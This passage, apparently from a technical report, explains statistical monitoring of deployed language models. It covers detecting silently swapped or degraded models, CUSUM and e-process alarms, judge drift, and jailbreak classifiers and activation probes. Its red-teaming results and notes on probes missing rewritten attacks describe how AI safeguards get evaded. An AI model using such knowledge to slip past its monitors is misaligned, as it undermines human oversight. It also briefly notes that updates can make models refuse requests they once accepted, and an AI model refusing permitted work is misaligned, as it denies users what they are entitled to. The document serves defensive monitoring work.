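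For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sources had the same preferences. The combined test gives most weight to the smallest of these probabilities. For example, if the probability is 0.001 for one prompt and 0.5 for each of the other four, the combined probability is about 0.005. A single prompt can therefore reveal a difference even if the two models answer the other four alike.

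Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, with each one posing in turn as each of the others. They report that, with 50 replies per prompt, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for four of the claimed models. In simulations, it could also identify the substitute and estimate its share of the traffic. The simulations used stored replies from models the researchers already knew, but a real reseller might use a model outside that set.

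The test can also reject a reseller that serves the right model. In another experiment, the researchers changed the settings or added instructions without changing the model. When the instructions were to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, the test rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, it still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at least 69% of checks. A rejection is therefore a good reason for the customer to ask questions, but it isn't proof of fraud. A reseller that recognises the test requests could also treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

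### When a change is also a decline

All these methods test for any difference, so they will also raise an alarm when a model improves. In one of the 37 changes in the log-probability study, a free model on the provider Chutes returned different tokens with the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

A larger difference doesn't necessarily mean more damage. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on coding tasks, the distance between two versions explained only 39% of the variation in the size of their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart even though neither version could do the tasks. For instance, Perplexity's version of one model wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit version of the same model wrote nonsense.

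To show a decline, a customer has to run its own tasks, with known answers, before and after the change. The provider may withdraw the old version without warning, so the customer needs to store each task's result in advance. It can then use the paired comparison described earlier, which can take hundreds of tasks. DailyBench, which ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A customer can save money by running a cheap change detector all the time and the full set of tasks only after an alarm and occasionally in between, in case the detector misses a change.

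The tasks should check refusals and output format as well as correct answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a silent update can make a model refuse requests it used to accept, or break the format that a customer's program expects. It recommends that customers test a new model version before adopting it, as they would with any other software. One extra sentence around a correct answer can stop a program from working, as in the coding test of 2023, and the customer who relies on that program is then worse off. If a different prompt fixes the problem, the model still has the ability and the customer may not need to switch models.

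The date of a detected change can also help explain a fall in the customer's results. The log-probability study found fewer than one suspected change per endpoint a year, so a fall that begins on the same day as a suspected change is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the detector shows nothing, the customer should also check its own prompts and tools, and whether its users have started making harder requests.

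## Deciding when a falling measure is a real change

A deployed system's quality score varies from day to day even when nobody has changed anything, so a company needs a rule for when a low score should raise an alarm. This rule differs from a threshold that flags a single exchange because it applies to a whole series of scores, which the company re-examines every day.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

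Suppose a company runs 500 tasks every night and the usual pass rate is 80%. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the nightly pass rate is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500), or 1.79 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm whenever the pass rate drops below about 77.1%.

On an unchanged system, a false alarm occurs on one night in twenty. The chance of no false alarm in 30 independent nights is 0.95^30, or 21%, so the chance of at least one is 79%. Over a year, this series alone would produce about 18 false alarms.

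The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 30 and test each night at the 0.17% level. The threshold then drops to 74.7%, and a real fall from 80% to 77% has only a 12% chance of triggering the alarm on any one night, so the company would wait more than eight nights on average.

People who look at a daily series without a threshold and search for an explanation afterwards can mistake chance variation for a real change. *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark for testing models every day, was trialled from 20 to 28 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance dipped slightly from 26 to 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The change may have caused the dip, but the trial covered several models over nine days, and a small dip in one of them would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

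### Adding up small shortfalls

A single night's test ignores the nights before it. Three slightly low nights in a row are stronger evidence than one, and the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. For a fall in quality the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + baseline − x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is tonight's pass rate, and S_t is the running total of shortfalls. The company subtracts a fixed allowance, k, every night. On an unchanged system the shortfalls average zero, so subtracting k tends to bring the total back down. The total cannot go below zero, so a long run of good nights cannot offset a later fall. If the pass rate drops by more than k, the total tends to rise until it passes h.

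*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting k to half the fall that the company wants to detect. It cites a 1986 proof that no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a fall of that size faster on average. For a 3-point fall, k would be 1.5 points. The software company SAS publishes tables for choosing h, and the closest k they include is 0.75 standard deviations, or 1.34 points. The example below uses that k and sets h at 3 standard deviations, or 5.37 points. The pass rates are invented, and the true rate falls from 80% to 77% before night 5.

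| Night | Pass rate | Shortfall from 80% | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 79.8% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 82.0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 77.8% | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 76.2% | 3.8 | 3.32 |
| 7 | 78.6% | 1.4 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 75.8% | 4.2 | 6.24 |

The alarm comes on night 8, although no single night was below the 74.7% needed to trigger the corrected nightly test. Engineers can also use the chart to estimate when the fall began. Bourazas's estimate is the first night after the total was last at zero, here night 5, so they can check the release log for that date.

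### Choosing h and k

Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The next table converts SAS's figures into percentage points for this series, with k still at 1.34 points. All times are averages.

| h (points) | Nights between false alarms | Nights to detect a 1.8-point fall | Nights to detect a 2.7-point fall | Nights to detect a 3.6-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 140 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
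| 5.4 | 443 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 6.7 | 1,376 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.0 | 4,252 | 15.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

With h at 5.4, a 3-point fall takes about four nights to detect. A test that judges each night separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take seven or eight.

Raising the alarm threshold h from 4.0 to 5.4 cuts false alarms from 2.6 a year to 0.8 and delays detection of a 2.7-point fall by one night. Raising it again to 6.7 delays detection by another night and prevents only half a false alarm a year. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how often real faults occur, how much a night of bad answers costs, and how long engineers spend on a false alarm. SAS describes a method that chooses the settings by minimising the total long-run cost, but a company would first have to estimate these costs.

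The choice of k determines which falls the chart detects best. The tables include two charts with nearly the same average time between false alarms, 737 and 716 nights. The first, with a k of 0.45 points, detects a 0.9-point fall in 29 nights, while the second, with a k of 1.79 points, takes 68. The second detects a 3.6-point fall faster, in 3.3 nights instead of 5.2. A company that would not act on a 0.9-point fall should prefer the second.

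The time between false alarms varies widely around these averages, according to the documentation for SigmaXL, a statistics program. A chart that averages 443 nights between false alarms has about a 6% chance of one in the first 30 nights, and a better than even chance of one within a year. A company that monitors 50 such series will get a false alarm about every nine nights. It may have to raise h on each chart and accept slower detection.

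### Getting the noise and the baseline right

The 1.79 points came from the binomial formula, which assumes that the company draws new tasks every night. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance in a score caused by differences in task difficulty from the variance that arises because the model can answer the same task differently each time. Re-running the same tasks leaves only the second kind, so the pass rate varies less than the formula predicts.

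Suppose that of the 500 tasks, 350 always pass, 50 always fail and 100 pass half the time. The average is still 80%, but only the 100 uncertain tasks can change the result. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 tasks, which is 1 percentage point. A 3-point fall is now three standard deviations. With k and h both at 1.5 points, SAS's table gives 550 nights between false alarms and an average of 1.7 nights to detect the fall. A company that kept the earlier settings would have almost no false alarms but take about four nights to detect the fall.

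The success rate on live traffic can vary more than the formula predicts, because exchanges in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a conversation as a connected sequence rather than a set of separate questions and answers. If 500 graded exchanges come from 100 conversations of five exchanges each, and results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, they contain as much information as 167 independent exchanges. The standard deviation of the success rate rises from 1.79 points to 3.1. Grading one exchange from each of 500 conversations avoids this increase.

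If the company sets the baseline 0.45 points too high, the average time between false alarms on the chart with h at 5.4 also falls, from 443 nights to 118. A baseline averaged over 16 nights has a standard error of 0.45 points, so there is about a one-in-six chance of setting it at least that much too high. A longer baseline period is safer, but only if the system was stable throughout it. Şenol's baseline was unstable because accuracy also fell in the long conversations that were supposed to represent normal behaviour. For one of his measures, no CUSUM threshold kept false alarms to 5% in most of the set-ups he tried. When he removed the background decline, the thresholds he had set on GPT-4o-mini still did not transfer to other models.

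### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system hasn't changed. Its settings only determine how long that takes on average. Some other methods have a similar weakness. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that ADWIN, a well-known drift detector, limits the chance of a false alarm within one window of data. The overall chance rises as the stream grows and the number of windows increases.

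An e-process limits the chance of ever raising one. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, describe it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting that the system fails more often than the company allows. Suppose the allowed failure rate is 20%. The gambler could choose a stake so that each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and each success multiplies it by 0.9625. If the system fails exactly 20% of the time, the expected multiplier is

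0.20 × 1.15 + 0.80 × 0.9625 = 1,

so the gambler expects no gain. If the system fails less often, the gambler expects to lose.

The company raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. On a healthy system, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. If it were higher, the gambler could stop at 20 and expect to leave with more than the one unit they started with, which is impossible when none of the bets has a positive expected gain. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Checking more often does not raise the limit, because it already covers every moment at which the wealth could reach 20. For a limit of 1%, the company would wait until the wealth reached 100.

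If the failure rate rises to 23% just as the betting begins, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 1,100 graded exchanges, or a little over two days at 500 a day. On a healthy system, the gambler slowly loses money. After 30 healthy days with the same stake, the wealth would typically be less than a trillionth of a unit, and the alarm would then take about a month of bad answers to go off. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay by never letting its total go below zero, but it gives up the permanent limit on false alarms. Dubey and Huo reduce the delay by setting each stake from past results, so the gambler bets little when there is no sign of trouble.

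Companies also change their systems on purpose, and each new version needs its own allowed failure rate, calculated from freshly graded examples. If each calculation has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of 100 independent calculations is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo instead divide one fixed error budget among all the calculations and continue the same bet from one version to the next.

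The test used recorded scores from a Qwen2.5 model on MMLU-Pro, with a total false-alarm limit of 5%. The system returned a shortlist of possible answers to each question and failed if the correct one was missing. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and never went off in the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

In another test, a weaker model replaced the original. The failure rate was 8.9% with the shortlist rule recalculated for the new model, within the 10% target, and 15.4% with the old rule. These are strong results, but the method needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, which live traffic seldom provides.

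### Telling a worse system from a changed judge

If a judge model does the grading, a fall in the scores may come from a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* describes a way to check for this, using an anchor set of 200 items that people have already graded. For every five new items that the current judge or a cheaper one grades, the current judge re-scores one anchor item chosen at random. Since the anchor items and their human grades never change, a lasting change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human grades must come from the judge.

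One group of e-processes monitors this gap and can raise an anchor alarm, while another monitors the scores of new items. If only the first group raises an alarm, the verdict is "judge", and if only the second does, it is "system". If both do, the verdict is "judge" when the anchor alarm comes first or follows the other alarm within a set number of items, called the guard window. Otherwise it is "system".

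The experiments used 1,498 chat answers and 1,498 summaries with human ratings. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, and any change began after the first 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. In another, the original judge stayed but was told to grade more strictly.

The table compares three ways of monitoring the same anchor scores. The rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, repeats an ordinary 5% significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM, and its threshold was set on 60 unchanged streams. In each cell the first figure is for chat answers and the second for summaries.

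| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the replacement judge | Detected the stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The rolling test checked the anchor scores about 240 times per stream, so it had a high false-alarm rate for the same reason daily testing does. Some of its apparent detections were also luck, since it raised the alarm before the judge had changed in 16 of 60 runs on chat answers and 10 of 60 on summaries. The e-process's false-alarm rate stayed well within its 10% limit.

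The e-process still missed the replacement judge in 17% of the summary streams. When it detected the change, it took a median of about 500 items on chat answers and 555 on summaries, compared with 130 and 168 for the rolling test. With a smaller anchor set of 50 items and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, it missed the replacement judge in 93% of runs on both datasets.

The full method also missed some real declines in the system. When the experiment made answers to creative-writing requests less helpful, the method gave the verdict "system" in 41 of 60 runs and "judge" in 2, and raised no alarm in the other 17. For a decline in summaries of posts about relationships, it gave the verdict "system" in 56 of 60 runs and "judge" in 2, and raised no alarm in the other 2.

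The judge's stricter grading caused another kind of error by lowering the scores of new items, which made the system look worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs on chat answers. Extending the window to 300 items reduced this to 10 runs. In half of the 120 runs the system had also got worse, and the paper counts "judge" as the right verdict there because the other alarm is no longer reliable. After a "judge" verdict, a company should therefore re-grade recent answers with a judge it trusts before deciding that the system is fine.

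A judge that becomes more lenient can't set off the main monitor, which looks only for falls, but its higher grades can hide a real decline until the anchor alarm sounds. The anchor set can also become outdated if the company's idea of a good answer changes, and people then have to grade the items again.

### Combining a few human grades with many from a model

A company can also use human grades to correct the judge continuously. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of human labels with many model labels.

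Suppose a judge model grades 1,500 exchanges and marks 18% as failures. People grade another 100 exchanges and find 24 failures, but the judge marks only 20 of the same 100 as failures. The judge's failure rate is 4 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 4 = 22%.

The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, provided people grade a random sample. It is less noisy than the human grades alone if the judge usually agrees with people. In this example, the 100 human grades alone have a standard error of 4.3 points. If the judge and the people disagree on eight of the 100 exchanges, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.0 points. People would have to grade about twice as many exchanges to get that from human grades alone. Because people keep grading new exchanges, the correction changes if the judge does.

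Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original failure rate by more than a chosen tolerance. As with an e-process, the limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the company checks.

In one test, a small Qwen model answered benchmark questions, which became harder after step 200. Each step supplied one human-labelled question and 15 model-labelled ones. The average failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm sounded at about step 500, or about step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the labelling model. With human labels alone, the alarm sounded at about step 530.

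That saves some time, but the method was still slow, even though the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. This is partly because it averages the failure rate over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose the rate is 20% for 200 steps and then jumps to 35%, and the tolerated rise is 5 points. The average takes another 100 steps to reach 25%. If the jump came after 2,000 steps, it would take 1,000. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect persistent declines. A company that wants faster alarms could restart the average every month, but it would have to divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

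### Weekly cycles, new users and launches

The Qwen model stayed the same throughout that test while the questions changed. An alarm on live traffic can likewise correctly detect a fall in the success rate when the system has no fault. Common causes of such a fall are weekly cycles, new groups of users and product launches.

**Weekly cycles.** Suppose a coding assistant succeeds on 82% of requests on weekdays and 75% at weekends, when more beginners use it. The weekly average is 80%. On the CUSUM chart with k at 1.34 and h at 5.37, each weekend day adds about 3.7 points to the running total, so the chart raises an alarm nearly every Sunday.

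The company can avoid this by comparing each day with the usual rate for that weekday. Eight weeks of records give only eight Mondays, so these baselines are noisier than one overall average, and public holidays need separate treatment.

Even without a weekly pattern, a slow day often follows another slow day. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM chart designed to run 200 days between false alarms runs only 38 if each day's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's. He corrects for this by predicting each day's value from the days before it and running the chart on the prediction errors.

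A new group of users, such as students in a large school system, may lower the overall success rate just by changing the mix of requests. To check, the company can weight each group's current success rate by that group's share of traffic before the students arrived. If the weighted rate is the same as before, the system probably hasn't developed a fault, but the students may still need better answers than they are getting.

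Splitting the traffic also helps to detect real declines. In *Who Drifted*, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic did. However, separate e-processes need stricter thresholds. With six topics, five grading criteria and a 10% overall limit on false alarms, each e-process has to reach 300 instead of 10 to signal a decline. Dividing users into hundreds of small groups makes the thresholds stricter still and leaves fewer graded exchanges in each group.

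A new model attracts people who want to test its limits, so requests may become harder on the same day the system changes. A new fault is also most likely at release, so turning off the alarms for launch week to prevent false ones risks missing a real problem. Xie notes that after such a change, a company may have to suspend the guarantees it calculated for the old system and rebuild them. Running the fixed tasks several times on the new version before release at least provides a baseline for the first day. If live scores then fall while fixed-task scores hold steady, the change in requests is more likely to be the cause, unless a fault affects something the tasks don't cover.

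A gradual release allows a better comparison, because the company can randomly assign 10% of users to the new version and compare them with the rest over the same days. Weekends and news events affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the new version. A fault in a layer that both versions share, such as routing, can lower both groups' scores and leave the difference unchanged, so the company also has to keep monitoring the overall scores during the release.

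## Screening single exchanges and setting the flagging threshold

A company can gather several nights of evidence before raising an alarm about falling quality, but to stop a harmful answer it has to judge a single exchange, often before the user has seen the whole response. Some probing can be detected only by combining evidence from many requests, though this analysis usually starts from the scores of single exchanges.

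### Scoring how unusual a text is

An anomaly score measures how far a request is from normal traffic. One way to calculate it is to have a language model compute the average log-probability of the request's tokens. A monitor might flag a request whose average is far below the usual figure. The same measure, applied to a model's own answer, can show how uncertain the model was. A company can also measure the distance between the request's embedding and those of the nearest ordinary requests. A third method is to train an autoencoder only on ordinary traffic. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar input badly, so its reconstruction error serves as the score.

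These methods need no examples of attacks, so they are attractive against new techniques. But harmless requests are often improbable text, such as a pasted error log, a poem in Welsh or a list of protein sequences. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines JailDAM, a detector whose autoencoder was trained only on harmless general-purpose images and questions. JailDAM gave harmless medical images almost the same range of scores as malicious inputs. These methods can also miss harmful requests written in ordinary prose.

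Because harmful exchanges are rare, most flags can be false even when the anomaly score catches every harmful exchange. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and flags the most unusual 0.1%. Even if all 1,000 are among the 100,000 flagged, 99% of the flags are wrong. An anomaly score is therefore more useful for choosing which exchanges people should read than for refusing requests.

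### Classifiers trained on text

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Real attacks are scarce, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated their examples at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers translated and reworded these to make more. They then fine-tuned Claude models to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The permitted list is essential for limiting wrong refusals because it supplies harmless examples close to the boundary.

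One classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This can prevent harm instead of just recording it. But a long, harmless answer has hundreds of chances to cross the threshold by accident, just as nightly testing gives a healthy system many chances to set off a false alarm.

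Smoothing the scores can prevent an isolated spike from triggering a flag. Suppose the monitor keeps a running score and averages it with each new token's score, weighting the two equally. A single score of 1 among zeros raises the running score only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would flag the run of three but not the single spike.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming it (attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. No jailbreak they reported got adequate answers to all ten target questions. One had appeared to, but only because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens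 after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to offer it to the public. An improved version with rules about chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. However, human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results are much weaker evidence about the improved version.

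### Probes on activations

A text classifier is a second language model, so running it adds to the computing cost, by 23.7% for the improved classifiers. An activation probe is much cheaper because it uses activations, which are numbers the main model has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. For the toy activations (2, −1, 3) and weights (0.5, 1, 0.2), the score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. A real probe does this with thousands of activations at every token and then has to combine the token scores into one.

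The method of combining them matters greatly on long inputs, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested probes that use activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, on inputs of up to about a million tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
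|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes differ in other ways too, but the pattern is easy to explain. A short harmful passage hardly changes the average score over a million tokens. Using the single highest score instead tends to cause false alarms, because a million harmless tokens nearly always include a few that look suspicious.

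Even the best of these three probes made far more mistakes on some subjects than on others. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as the classifier, flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. A false-positive rate averaged over all traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often a security researcher's harmless requests will be flagged. The best probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

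Since a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, a company can run it on everything and use the expensive model only for doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for this cascade. The cascade passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest, about 8%, to Gemini for a decision. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that a false positive at the first stage wastes only computing time, as long as the next stage corrects it.

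### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic adopted this design in January 2026. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduces Constitutional Classifiers++, a cascade meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier. This classifier judges the request and the answer together. The earlier system judged them separately, so it could miss harm apparent only from the two together.

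The system then combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose the probe gives 2, equivalent to an 88% probability, and the classifier gives −4, or about 2%. The combined score is

0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7,

which is equivalent to 33%. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision is worthwhile because the two make partly different mistakes. On Anthropic's red-teaming data, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of a text classifier than the scores of two text classifiers were with each other.

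From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade on production traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been refused. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a classifier of whole exchanges on all traffic.

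Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. These percentages are relative to the compute used by the guarded model, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage when that model uses more compute. The new design may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The rate was 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. A single discovery is weak evidence of a lower rate, because at the old rate the testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. All these results also come from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

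### What the 0.05% measures

The new refusal rate of 0.05% and the earlier rate of 0.38% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish the 87% drop that Anthropic reports.

Sharma and colleagues got the first figure by comparing refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, so chance alone could move the figure by about 0.17 points in either direction. The 0.05% is the total share of queries that the new classifiers marked for refusal in a month. It has no baseline to subtract, and it covers a different model and a wider set of forbidden topics.

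Whether refusals are counted per query or per conversation may matter most. If each query has a 0.05% chance of refusal and a conversation contains eight queries, about 0.4% of conversations will include at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent. Two equally strict systems could therefore produce the two published figures. Anthropic has also compared its systems side by side by share of queries refused, and the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the previous generation to 0.050%.

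Neither figure is a false-positive rate, which counts only harmless cases. The relation between the two is

refusal rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate).

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the measurement covered all production queries. If some of the refused queries were harmful, the false-positive rate was lower than 0.05%. The difference is probably small, because very few people ask for help with such weapons. A low refusal rate does not show that a system is accurate, because a system that misses harmful queries can also have a low rate.

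### What happens when harm is very rare

A false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible. Suppose that a classifier with this rate and 90% recall screens 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 900 of the harmful exchanges and misses 100. It also flags 0.05% of the other 99,999,000, or about 50,000. Its precision is

900 ÷ (900 + 50,000) ≈ 1.8%.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.0009%, or nine in a million.

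A second classifier can greatly improve precision. Suppose the company sends the 50,900 flagged exchanges to another classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and keeps only those it also flags. If the two classifiers make errors independently, 810 harmful and 500 harmless exchanges remain. Precision rises to 62%, while recall falls to 81%.

The two classifiers rarely err independently. Both can wrongly flag a pharmacology student's question about toxins for the same reason, especially if they were trained on similar examples. The first classifier has already wrongly flagged every harmless exchange that reaches the second, so the second's false-positive rate on those exchanges is likely to be well above 1%.

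| System | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Two, with independent errors | 810 | 500 | 62% | 81% |
| Two, where the second wrongly flags 20% of the harmless exchanges it receives | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% | 81% |

Shared errors have one benefit, which is that they can raise combined recall. If the harmful exchanges that the first classifier flags are also easy for the second, the second may flag 98% of them instead of 90%, and the combined recall is then 88%.

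### Setting the threshold by cost

Lowering the threshold catches more harm and produces more false flags. To choose between them, a company can put a cost on each kind of error. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless exchange, and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting the exchange pass has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

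(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the company should flag anything with more than a 1% probability of harm. A precision of 1.8% can therefore be acceptable. The single classifier above produces about 56 false flags for each harmful exchange it finds, so its flags as a whole are worth having if a miss is more than 56 times as bad as a false flag. The company should still test the rule on the exchanges just above the threshold, where the probability of harm is lower than the average for all flagged exchanges.

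The rule requires p to be a true probability, so that 2% of the exchanges with a p of 2% are harmful. Raw classifier scores seldom meet this condition. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and gives an exchange a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, and the actual probability is about 0.1%.

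The threshold also depends on what a flag leads to. An extra automated check takes few resources, so it makes sense even when the probability of harm is very low. Refusing to answer is worse for the user, and suspending an account can shut down a business's product. A company therefore needs a separate threshold for each action.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions. The weights apply to rates, and harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so one percentage point of false positives covers many more exchanges than one point of misses. If there are about 100 million exchanges a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, a point of false positives is about a million exchanges a day and a point of misses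 is ten. The weights then imply that a single missed attack is about 10,000 times worse than a single false flag, even though the weight on false positives is ten times larger.

The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Their chosen type of probe then flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short requests but missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the weight at 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. Nobody can say precisely how much harm a missed attack does, but a company that sets its threshold without choosing a weight still implicitly decides how much missed attacks matter relative to false alarms.

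### Reviewer capacity and guaranteed rates

Companies that have people check the flags may set the threshold to produce as many flags as the reviewers can handle. At five minutes each, the 1,310 daily flags from the two independent classifiers take 109 hours to review, which requires about 16 people working seven hours a day. The 50,900 daily flags from the single classifier would require about 600 people.

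This method is practical, but the number of reviewers does not depend on the amount of harm. If attacks increase tenfold, the threshold has to rise to keep the number of flags constant, and the company stops reviewing exchanges it would have reviewed the week before. Under the cost rule, those exchanges would still be worth reviewing, and the company would need more staff.

Another option is to fix the false-positive rate in advance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The company scores a set of n harmless examples and picks the most sensitive threshold for which

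(number flagged + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

is no more than the permitted rate. With 1,999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag up to 19 of them. The added 1 allows for the limited size of the sample. For a limit of 0.05%, the company needs at least 1,999 examples, and with exactly that many it can't flag any.

This formula keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps it there with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but misses more harm. Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead guarantee a maximum share of missed cases, but it may then raise many false alarms.

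The guarantee limits false alarms, but the monitor still needs an informative score to catch bad outputs. In one test, the monitor looked for wrong solutions by a small Mistral model to mathematical reasoning problems. With a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, it found more than 90% of them using scores from a model trained to check each step, but only about half using the Mistral model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. The test used false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%, and even the lowest is 100 times the 0.05% in the example above.

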